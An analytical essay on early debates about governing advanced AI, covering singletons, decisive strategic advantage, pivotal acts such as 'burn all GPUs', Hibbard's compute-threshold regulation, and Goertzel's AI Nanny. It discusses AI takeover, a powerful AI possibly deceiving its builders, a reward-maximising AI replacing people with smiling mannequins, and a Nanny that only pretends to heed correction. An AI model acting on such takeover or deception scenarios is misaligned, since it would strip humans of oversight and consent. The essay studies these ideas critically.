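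When a correspondent worried about minorities, Yudkowsky accepted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thought that would amount to the programmers taking over the world, and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He would allow the programmers an off switch, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. After that, the decision would be irrevocable, and only the AI could correct any error the judge had missed.

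### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), nine years after his note on singletons, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the lead that could produce one, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. According to a 2020 summary on the Productivity Readers blog, he thought a machine that reached strong superintelligence months before any other might have time to deal with its potential rivals and form a singleton. The book also contains advice on collaboration between projects.

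Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, ran an online reading group on the book, and its members argued about the idea in the comments on her *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One suggested that the United States might have dominated the world in 1945 by attacking Soviet cities with its first atom bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its army and territory and most of its manufacturing. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group inside the country would have struggled to. Her point is a serious problem for the small-team scenario, because the bombs were useful only to someone with an air force.

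Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calculated that if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion, a modest fraction of the world's output. He also thought that governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let it steal everyone else's. He believed a decisive advantage required a rapid and surprising change, such as a company with 0.01% of the world's resources suddenly finding that its assets were worth 90% of the total. He thought clearer communication and better decisions could make such a surprise much less likely. That is a reason to work on governance, because people are less likely to be surprised if they know what the leading projects are doing.

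Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disagreed that a sudden jump was necessary. A lead of fixed length can become more valuable as progress speeds up. If technology doubles in power every year, a project a year ahead is twice as strong as its nearest rival. If the doubling time falls to a month and the project is still a year ahead, it is about 4,000 times as strong (2¹²). But rivals may not stay a year behind, and Kokotajlo also set out the opposing view, in which trade and theft spread new technology and coalitions form against the leader. A few nations became extremely powerful during the Industrial Revolution, but there were always enough of them to keep one another in check.

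### The pivotal act

If a project with a decisive advantage didn't want to govern the world, it could take one action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and then leave the rest to other people. Yudkowsky and others called such an action a pivotal act, and for a time MIRI built its plans around one.

His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train most AI. His reasoning resembled the deck-of-cards argument. If a careful team builds a safe AI and does nothing else, a less careful laboratory may destroy the world six months later, or an open-source group a year later. An AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop them, because if it could, people could already have stopped them without it. He concluded that the act had to be powerful and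 that the AI carrying it out would be dangerous.

Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepted that unsafe AI could cause human extinction and that somebody had to stop reckless projects, but he objected to laboratories planning to do it themselves by force. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) lists what such a plan might involve: hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns to shut them down, or threatening them until they gave in.

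He thought the intention alone would do harm, long before anyone could act on it. A laboratory that planned this would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they would struggle to trust outsiders or, eventually, one another. Competitors would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety and race harder. If the laboratory did gain a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before someone stopped them, even though the AI might be deceiving them.

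Critch also argued that even if someone must stop the dangerous projects, it doesn't follow that the first team to build a powerful AI must do so alone. The team would probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way, and could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. The outsiders could then help bring in regulation. He supported developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but didn't want AI laboratories planning to build them. In his second post he imagined states and companies each installing part of a network of pulse emitters that would shut down rogue AIs, and called this a pivotal process.

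Defenders of pivotal acts replied that Critch was taking the hard part for granted. One commenter wrote that "humanity should do X" was not a plan, and that calling something the United Nations' job was no use if nobody could persuade the United Nations to care. Yudkowsky asked who would control Critch's emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans were, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* argued that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions. On this view, a general suspicion of heroic plans is no help in the one situation that might require such a plan.

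Yudkowsky was right that a worldwide network able to disable computers would need authority over countries that didn't want it. But several governments that can watch and overrule one another would have a different kind of authority from one company's staff, even if both would frighten people. Much of the dispute is about whether evidence could persuade governments in time, and none of the replies could show that it couldn't. Another commenter on Critch's first post argued that a plan with more political ability behind it needs less technical ability, and that a realistic plan would need some of both.

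Defenders could also point out that a pivotal act, unlike an agreement, has to work only once. If a treaty has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, and every breakdown is fatal, the chance of surviving 14 years is about 49%. But states can often repair a treaty. If they repair nine out of ten breakdowns before anyone builds a dangerous AI, the chance rises to about 93%. A team that releases a powerful AI with the wrong goals may be unable to correct the mistake, which is the danger Bostrom described in 2005.

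### How would rivals react?

By the 2020s, some writers were recommending that a state, rather than a small team, seek the decisive advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, presented superintelligence as a race against China with the free world's survival at stake.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accepted the assumptions behind this advice but argued that they count against it. If the first superintelligence would let its owner cancel out everyone else's nuclear deterrent, and governments know this, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories. The leading state could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves.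 The state might also lose control of its AI, or the AI's controllers might gain enough power at home to end democracy.

If racing is this dangerous, racing alone might score 2 in the table instead of 4. Holding back is then better if the other state holds back (3 against 2), and racing is better if the other state races (1 against 0). Katzke and Futerman called this a trust dilemma. On these numbers, each state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Inspectors who can show each side what the other is doing may therefore be enough, without a singleton to impose fines.

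Their argument is about large state projects, which are hard to hide. A small team with little hardware might escape attack by working in secret, much as Yudkowsky intended in 2000 to conceal the timing of the Singularity. But a team that hides its plan cannot ask anyone's permission, so secrecy makes the problem of legitimacy worse.

### Many AIs instead of one

Some people doubted that anyone should aim for a single dominant mind. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, transcribed by a member of Grace's reading group, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a large population of people and AIs under a shared constitution. Humans would probably be too slow to monitor the AIs, but AIs could monitor one another, and each would have an interest in stopping any that broke the rules.

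The Foresight Institute, which had hosted the gathering where Yudkowsky discussed founding his own organisation, later published a fuller case against a singleton. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued that civilisation is already a superintelligence, since it solves far more problems than any person can. They said it serves many different purposes because it consists largely of voluntary dealings, which people enter only when they expect to benefit. They thought it unlikely that anyone would design a better replacement, and called the plans of Bostrom and Yudkowsky a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario at best. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they held that political thought had advanced when people moved from asking who should rule to asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

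They agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a slow one. But they argued that if designers could give the first powerful AI the right goal, the designers could also stop it from taking over. They could release many copies at once to serve different people, so that no copy could dominate the others. The designers would then not have to settle what humanity really wants, a question philosophers have failed to answer for thousands of years.

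This proposal works only if the leading team chooses to share its advantage and the AIs cannot easily break into one another's computers. Peterson and colleagues considered much better computer security a precondition. They thought that engineers had known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s but that the industry had not adopted them. The proposal also leaves open what happens when a later team builds an AI without the same restraint, the problem a pivotal act was meant to solve.

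For nanotechnology, they proposed a network of automatic watchers that would monitor one another and act against any that malfunctioned. All parties would have to deploy it at the same time. They wrote that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", which is close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton, although no one institution would control it. They had "no simple answer" to the danger that whichever side finished its defences first might strike before the others were ready, and that fear of this could push even peaceful states to attack.

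## What happened when a critic called for regulation in 2003?

Before Omohundro and the Foresight writers proposed dividing power among many AIs, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had asked for government regulation. He had published a column on superintelligent machines in 2001 and then a book, and he posted to the same mailing lists as Yudkowsky. On 9 May 2003 he sent two of those lists a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI.

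### The critique and the six assumptions

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the Singularity Institute's (SIAI's) neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky had argued in *Creating Friendly AI* for trusting the leading researchers over Congress. Hibbard thought the researchers' good intentions would matter little because they would not own the machines. They would publish their ideas, sell them, or develop them as employees. A government might also seize their ideas, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. He therefore expected the most powerful AIs to run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations" rather than the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks.

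He expected corporations to build AIs that valued profit, and governments to build AIs that valued political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could make them protect everyone else's interests, and that it would need an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He compared this to the regulation of cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also complained that the guidelines left words such as "valid" and "good" undefined, so a company could define them to suit itself and still claim to follow the guidelines.

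Hibbard worried about selfish owners, but Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that the real danger was people destroying the world by accident. He wrote that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who could give an AI chosen values could also give it values that fairly represented the whole species, and he could hardly believe they would use this ability for something "small and mean". Anyone who could not would get an AI that did something other than what they had asked for. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because people who did not understand intelligence might still produce it by brute force, but they could not produce Friendliness that way.

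Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard's politics depended on, and rejected them all. Hibbard (2003) replied on 11 May under the same subject line.

| What Yudkowsky thought regulation assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He had never said "short-term"; intelligence involves foreseeing long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but nobody keeps important ones secret from powerful organisations for long |
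| There is no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI, and everyone improves at about the same rate | "Where did this come from?" His book discussed how to train young AIs and how AI would evolve |
| AI morality is easy, and anyone can make an AI that does anything | He had never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Governments regulate nuclear energy, and nobody claims that this is simple |
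| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and society gains more by controlling them than it loses by overruling abler people | AIs built for profit may enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for victory may kill many people |

Hibbard was right that a government can regulate a difficult technology. But reactor inspectors know a lot about how reactors fail, and in 2003 nobody had a theory that would let an inspector work out an AI's goals from its design. Yudkowsky admitted that his own theory was incomplete. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them. In his last answer, Hibbard explained why owners and the public might want different things, but he did not address what would be lost by overruling more capable people.

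Hibbard also passed over the assumption about speed. His book may well have discussed how AIs would evolve, but Yudkowsky was asking whether the first one to improve itself would leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky was just as brief about Hibbard's strongest point, the warning about wealthy organisations. He replied that he was "not for sale at any price", which was no help if other researchers were for sale or a government took the work.

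Yudkowsky's remark about brute force also supports regulation more strongly than he seems to have noticed. If the danger comes from organisations with enormous computers and little understanding, a government can reduce it by restricting who runs those computers, without understanding any AI's morality. Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting bans to fail, but of his six assumptions, this rule depends only on part of the second, that computing power matters a great deal.

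### How quickly would it happen?

On 23 May, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described what he saw as the main disagreement in the discussion on the SL4 list, where many of the Institute's supporters wrote. Some people thought a hard takeoff, starting from a radical insight in AI design, was reasonably likely. Others expected gradual progress, which would leave time for regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring the safeguards available in a soft takeoff, while much of what the Institute said applied to a hard one. He expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find that very reassuring.

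Hibbard (2003) quoted this message in his reply of 26 May and largely accepted the diagnosis. He expected machine intelligence to increase very quickly eventually, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which might themselves be decades away. He thought no current research was making real progress on what he called the grounding problem, which is connecting a word such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He also argued that good judgement comes from experience. People need decades to mature, and a superintelligent machine might learn faster but have more to learn.

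He agreed that regulation would come too late if the public had no time to react. The two men largely agreed about what would follow from a sudden jump, but disagreed about whether to expect one. Neither had much evidence. Hibbard was generalising from people and animals, which cannot copy what they have learned directly into another brain, and Yudkowsky was basing his argument on a seed AI that nobody had built.

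Although Hibbard called for regulation, he thought that rules would be counterproductive at that stage of research, and that the political drive for them would not become serious until machines showed real intelligence. In 2003 he wanted people to accept the need for regulation and start informing the public. Members of the Institute could have done this while still working on a design for a sudden takeoff.

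Hibbard's answers to the usual objections were uneven. Some worried that rules would slow down honest projects and let outlaws win. He replied that outlaws would be slowed by having to hide their computers and staff, and that a government could outspend them. The American federal budget was about $2.3 trillion, and he could imagine a safe-AI project on that scale once voters were frightened. This reply is strong if AI is expensive but weak if a small team can build it cheaply. Hibbard called the possibility of unregulated countries "a disturbing problem". He hoped that dictatorships would keep disappearing and that the richer democracies would build AI first.

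### One specific regulation

On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, in enough detail to be enforceable, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said this challenge had "so far defeated every single proponent of AI regulation".

Hibbard (2003) replied three days later, after admitting that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement. His rule would cover any machine that learns and can perform at least 10¹⁵ operations per second. He chose the threshold so that machines below it would not be much more intelligent than people. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more power could apply for an exemption. A machine covered by the rule would have to start with "human happiness" as its only reinforcement value, which is what its learning process rewards.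 Another program, trained by experts in human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

He proposed two ways to enforce the rule. The strict one would allow only a government project, like the Manhattan Project, to build learning machines above the threshold. The looser one would also license private projects, but inspectors would work inside their design teams and designers would have to prove that they complied. In both cases the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

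The strict version also controlled chips, because they are used everywhere but made in few places. Manufacturers could build a mechanism into every powerful chip that would shut it down if someone used it in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, governments could stop open sales of the most powerful chips and supply them only to certified centres. The police could recruit informers, since it is hard to do something as ambitious as creating AI without many people knowing. Treaties would prohibit military use of large learning machines and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

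Whatever its faults, the proposal met the challenge, with a threshold, a requirement and several ways of catching people who broke the rule. It would also have disrupted little research. Hibbard's example of a facility where machine intelligence was likely to appear ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, and a machine would have to be 25 times as fast as that to come under the rule. If speeds doubled every eighteen months, reaching the threshold would take about seven years.

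The threshold was useful only if intelligence needed a lot of hardware. Hibbard listed several "wild cards" that could upset his plan, including the possibility that Novamente, an AI project, might reach human level with only 10¹¹ operations per second. That is a ten-thousandth of his threshold, and a single chip of the kind he was willing to leave on open sale could have supplied it. His enforcement plan would therefore have failed in the small-team scenario, the case that worried Yudkowsky most. The strict version also had a political weakness, because it gave the most powerful AI to a government, and Hibbard had warned that governments would build AIs to seek political and military power. He relied on an aggressive public movement to keep the government honest.

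Yudkowsky attacked the requirement itself. He wrote that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. He said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's kind of AI because it was invariably fatal.

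On 30 May, Hibbard (2003) quoted these objections and replied that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness involves family life, food, freedom and friends. He said he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice but had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. But he already cared about his wife, while the machine's builders still had to find out how to make it care about people when its training rewarded it for faces and voices. This gap in his proposal was a serious fault, and writing the requirement into law would have been dangerous.

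The objections Hibbard quoted do not apply to the chip controls, licences or inspectors, which could have enforced a different requirement just as well. The ban Yudkowsky sarcastically suggested is also a specific regulation. Forbidding a design known to be bad is often easier than prescribing a good one, and a regulator who accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning could have started with that ban.

### Contempt for democracy

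In notes he added below his critique, Hibbard accused the Institute's side of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". It reminded him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s, whose movements had also claimed to act for humanity. He gave two messages as examples.

In the first message, from 21 May, Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote that most Americans believed in demons, could not find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra. She called Hibbard's faith in these people touching. This sounds like contempt, but a message to an open mailing list is poor evidence of an organisation's views.

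The second, by Yudkowsky (2003), made a different argument. He wrote on 29 May that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that democracy conferred only the illusion of infallibility. He considered Congress dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and he thought people filled with "the holy indignation of the voters" lacked the humility to survive the Singularity. He saw Hibbard's draft as an example of how democracy would get everyone killed.

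Yudkowsky's argument was about competence, and the mannequins gave it some force. It was not quite contempt for ordinary people, since he wanted the AI to represent the whole species. But Hibbard had acknowledged to him that AI safety was not "a sure thing" even with democratic control. Hibbard argued that somebody would decide, and that voters can dismiss a government but not a private team. He had written in his draft that anyone who respected humanity enough to want a safe Singularity for it should also respect people enough to seek their consent. In the part of his message that Hibbard preserved, Yudkowsky did not mention consent. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and left readers to decide whether they trusted their representatives or the Institute.

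### Would the Institute act before governments could?

In 2004, the Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* carried Yudkowsky's announcement of his essay on extrapolated volition. He joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was "okay with this".

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, agreed that the new theory had removed the undefined words, but objected that it still ignored the politics that would come before the Singularity. As he read it, the Institute's only path to Friendly AI was to finish first. He found it hard to imagine the Institute beating competitors that included Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Department of Defense and the Japanese government.

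Hibbard expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison even if the Institute did come first. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government did the same to Davida because his work threatened its ability to break foreign codes. The case supports Hibbard's claim that governments will intervene in a small project, but it also shows the limits of intervention, because he added that the government had since more or less given up trying to suppress cryptography. Officials would also have to notice a project in time to take it over. A hard takeoff might not give them the chance, although an organisation that published its aims on the web could hardly count on surprising them.

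Yudkowsky had acknowledged that the AI might fail to find a coherent wish among humankind and so decline to create superintelligent minds. Hibbard also asked what would then stop other people from creating them by other means.

In May 2006, Hibbard turned to the Singularity Summit, a public meeting at Stanford. Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that none of the speakers' statements suggested they would argue for regulating intelligent machines. He thought Bostrom might, but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of it. When a correspondent suggested that he submit questions instead, Hibbard (2006), in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asked whether the Institute intended to build AI before anyone else and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government?

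Hibbard's archived copy of the question includes no reply. Yudkowsky's secretive plan of January 2000 amounted to a yes, but he had disowned his work from that period. His chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he was then drafting, also relied on one careful team finishing first. The Institute would presumably have objected to "take over the world", because it wanted the AI to carry out humanity's wishes and not its own. That objection doesn't answer the second half of the question, about what would happen if another team finished first.

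By June, Yudkowsky and Hibbard were arguing about Yudkowsky's draft chapter, which quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build machines that love human happiness. Yudkowsky (2006) explained in *Two draft papers* that he quoted it because his editors wanted him to name the people he was arguing against, and Hibbard had published the idea in a peer-reviewed journal. He also wrote that Hibbard seemed to think Friendly AI was a fairly easy theoretical problem and that "the main issue" was political.

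In the draft, Yudkowsky asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could tell a picture from a person. Yudkowsky replied that it could tell them apart and still put both in the category it had learned to value. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that the AI could keep learning its categories from human agreement. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, because the AI might build tiny loudspeakers that broadcast approval.

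Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here, and his later post *Magical Categories* opened with the same quotation from Hibbard. Readers who knew of Hibbard only from that post or the book would have known him as someone who had proposed a faulty AI design, and might never have learned that he had also drafted a scheme for inspecting computer centres.

### The dialogue of 2012

Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Institute, was more willing to discuss politics. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) is an exchange of letters written from April to July. They began by agreeing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) was likely within the century and posed a risk to human existence. Hibbard worried more about an AI that learned its owners' values accurately and dominated everybody else for their benefit than about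 one that failed to learn human values. He added that the Institute's own aims would require politics, because somebody would have to enforce a safe design once one existed.

Muehlhauser called the political problem very hard and was unsure whether it was harder than the technical one. This was a real change from "nothing to fight over". He was also more hopeful about slowing AI down than Hibbard, who thought the commercial, military and medical motives for progress made that impossible. Muehlhauser suggested persuading a few leading researchers to stop, the way the physicist Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project, and getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he saw that the second idea might start an arms race instead.

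Hibbard asked how to build a political movement for AI that benefits everyone. Muehlhauser mentioned the Institute's summits and a website, but doubted that educating the public would help much, because history suggested that the masses might not make wise decisions with such complex information. He thought experts might do just as badly. Hibbard pointed to successes in environmental protection, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control, and suggested building on existing worries about privacy and jobs. He also wanted more AI experts to talk about the risks on television. Muehlhauser did not take this up. In his next letter he returned to the difficulty of giving a machine human values, which was the subject of most of the remaining correspondence.

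Hibbard acknowledged that he had no solution to the technical problem, and he attributed the difference between them to intuition. At the end he still feared an AI that served a few people, while Muehlhauser was equally worried about well-meaning builders who underestimated unintended consequences.

Two months later Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, withdrew the technical idea behind his draft regulation. He now accepted that an AI rewarded for human satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, a problem close to Yudkowsky's objection about the euphoric drug. He still rejected the claim about smiling faces, and called it moot. Withdrawing the idea removed the only requirement his draft had placed on an AI's values, but the case for monitoring large computers had never depended on that requirement.

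## Who else proposed ways to govern advanced AI before 2014?

Hibbard was unusual in drafting a detailed regulation, but others outside the Singularity Institute also considered how governments and scientists might control advanced AI. Their ideas ranged from giving up the research to building one AI that would police all the others.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of such ideas, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued that a proposal has to explain how nearly all AIs, not just some, will either be safe from the start or be unable to do much harm. In practice, this means asking what happens when somebody refuses to go along.

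### Giving up the research

Joy's article in *Wired*, whose "we" Yudkowsky had objected to, was about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. Joy thought these differed from other technologies because they might all copy themselves. An engineered virus, unlike a gun, can make more of itself. He wanted people to limit their pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". In a defence of this reproduced on *Suggested Solutions*, a Stanford course-project page, he accepted that society had long valued open access to information, but thought people should reconsider even that if unlimited research put everyone in danger of extinction.

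Joy's plan relied mainly on scientists' consciences. Computer scientists and engineers would take a kind of Hippocratic oath not to do research that could lead to an AI capable of displacing the human race. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that this would fail. He expected many scientists to refuse the oath because they didn't share Joy's forecast. Governments that needed better computers for defence might not let their scientists keep it, and private industry would pay scientists well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to comply would struggle to predict which discoveries would eventually help AI. The oath was also a unanimous strategy in Yudkowsky's sense, because a single scientist who broke it might make the crucial advance.

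McGinnis did not think a treaty would do much better. Inspectors struggle to catch nuclear cheating even though building a bomb takes a few known technologies and a lot of infrastructure. There are many possible routes to AI, and he thought the research "can be done in a garage". A government might be unable to enforce a ban even on its own residents. If the United States stopped, he expected the main effect would be to give rogue states more reason to continue.

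James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the danger but not the remedy. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), he pointed out that governments had never managed to completely prohibit a technology with valuable peaceful uses. His best example was the Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States signed in 1972. The Soviet Union also signed it, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. A complete ban can also stop the people who obey it from developing defences. For example, doctors can't develop a smallpox vaccine without working on smallpox.

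Goertzel and Pitt (2012) added an argument about timing in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had described the SL4 list's disagreement over takeoff speed, wrote the paper with Joel Pitt, a colleague at his company Novamente. They imagined an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would make it obvious to politicians that human-level AI was coming. Before then, they argued, a ban would have to cover search engines, trading programs and military logistics, which were already too useful to give up. Afterward, some countries would ban AI, others would race ahead, and negotiators would be too slow to stop them. However, governments might have time to agree on treaties if severe technical problems stalled progress just after the Sputnik moment.

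They also doubted that anyone could specify what to ban, because a recent workshop of a dozen experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards general intelligence and reached no firm conclusion. This is a problem for a law that forbids "general" AI, but Hibbard's 2003 draft had avoided most of it by using a machine's operations per second, which an inspector can measure without knowing what intelligence is.

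The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to give up only the most dangerous lines of work, an approach he called "fine-grained relinquishment". Despite their many disagreements, he and Joy published a joint statement in the *New York Times* in 2005 condemning the online publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications. This request was far more workable than Joy's original one because it was clear what had to stay unpublished, whereas nobody in 2005 could have identified equivalent information about AI.

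### Watching for dangerous programs

In his chapter, Hughes called for international agreements that would create agencies to watch laboratories and check compliance, with penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military action. He took the International Atomic Energy Agency as a starting point but thought AI would need more intrusive monitoring, because small laboratories are harder to find than nuclear plants. He considered the idea of a facility "completely irrelevant" for AI and thought surveillance would have to run through the world's computer networks. He suggested that the companies and public bodies already fighting computer viruses could work with the police and military to look for programs that had developed a will of their own.

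In 2006, Hibbard complained that no speaker at the Singularity Summit seemed likely to argue for regulation. Hughes argued for it at the 2007 Summit in San Francisco. His example in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007) was the Storm Worm, a malicious program that had reportedly taken over as many as two million computers. When a security researcher tried to examine it, the infected machines flooded the researcher's connection with traffic. Hughes worried less about a brilliant designed mind than about programs evolving on the internet, which could do a lot of damage even if they were no smarter than cockroaches.

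Hughes's network of virus-hunters might well notice a strange program spreading between computers, but it wouldn't notice a team working on a machine in its own basement. If that team's AI reached the internet only after a hard takeoff, the alarm would come too late. Hughes also wanted to encourage open societies, where trade unions, campaigners and staff can report suspicious research. This would partly solve the problem, but it works better for a large company than for a handful of like-minded volunteers.

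At the Summit he also proposed licences, arguing that people who run something as dangerous as a car should have to show that they can handle it, as drivers do. He suggested that if only governments should own nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own AIs above a certain level, but he didn't say how to measure that level. He also thought the police would probably need powerful AIs, and compared the difficulty of controlling them to that of steering an elephant across a battlefield.

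The history in Hughes's chapter is discouraging for his own plan. The United States and Russia had refused "anytime, anywhere" inspections of each other's nuclear sites in the 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Bush administration pulled out of the effort to add them in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets. The United Nations had failed to force Iraq, Iran or North Korea to cooperate with inspectors. Hughes admitted that his proposal might sound as unrealistic as Joy's. He replied that people had dealt with toxic chemicals and unsafe cars by educating the public and pressing for new laws, and that this time they had to do it worldwide and before the first disaster. Such a campaign would take decades, and Yudkowsky thought there would not be that much time.

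### Paying for the safe kind

McGinnis accepted most of Yudkowsky's case against bans, but he wanted the United States to fund research on Friendly AI. He had read *Creating Friendly AI*, and he explained in a footnote that the Singularity Institute seemed to want the government to take a hands-off approach, whereas he thought public money could help friendly designs stay ahead of unfriendly ones.

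He considered a prize but thought nobody could yet define the finished product clearly enough to award one. He preferred the model of the National Institutes of Health, which fund American medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. This answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint about legislators, since Congress would have to provide the money but not understand the designs.

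McGinnis's plan relies on the funded projects staying ahead of any defector. If their AIs kept a lead in computing power, they could help find ways to stop dangerous ones. But his own premises make this lead doubtful. If AI research can be done in a garage, an unfunded team with a clever idea might overtake the grant-holders, and a programme that starts "quite modest and inexpensive" would not obviously prevent that. Funding also speeds up AI in general, and the panels would have no power over people who never applied. The extra speed did not worry McGinnis, because he expected AI to help society judge the risks of other new technologies.

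He also wanted the United States to keep building robotic weapons. He thought they might reduce deaths, since an army that risks only machines has less reason to shoot first. He acknowledged that this might seem to conflict with Friendly AI. But he trusted the United States and other advanced countries to be careful, which a rival government would have had little reason to do.

### The AI Nanny and open development

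In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that technology was letting people do more damage with less money and skill, that regulators were too slow to keep up, and that nobody knew how to build the Friendly AI Yudkowsky wanted. He therefore suggested first building a less ambitious AI, one clever enough to stop people from destroying themselves but designed not to improve itself quickly.

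The Nanny would have worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, help abolish disease and scarcity, and avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel admitted was arbitrary, this singleton would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI. In the meantime, people could work out what sort of future they wanted. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), Goertzel also considered a version that would hold back the Singularity for ever.

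When people told him that this would require a world government, he replied, "OK, yes it would … sort of." Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever had, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking anybody. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the danger. But if leaders became that willing to cooperate, they could agree on inspections and would have less need for a Nanny. In their 2012 paper, he and Pitt listed the difficulty of bringing the Nanny to power ethically as a serious obstacle.

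Muehlhauser and Salamon of the Singularity Institute raised a technical objection. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, they suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already heard a stronger version of this objection, that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI, and found it implausible. Unlike a Friendly AI, the Nanny would be forbidden to rewrite itself into something vastly cleverer.

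He was right that this removes one hard problem, but somebody still has to give the Nanny goals that it will interpret as people intended. If they get these wrong, the Nanny will already control the robots. Goertzel called this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and added a goal of staying open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but it might misunderstand that goal too. He described the Nanny as only mildly superhuman, but also as perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. If the gap were that large, people might not be able to tell whether it was considering their suggestions or only pretending to.

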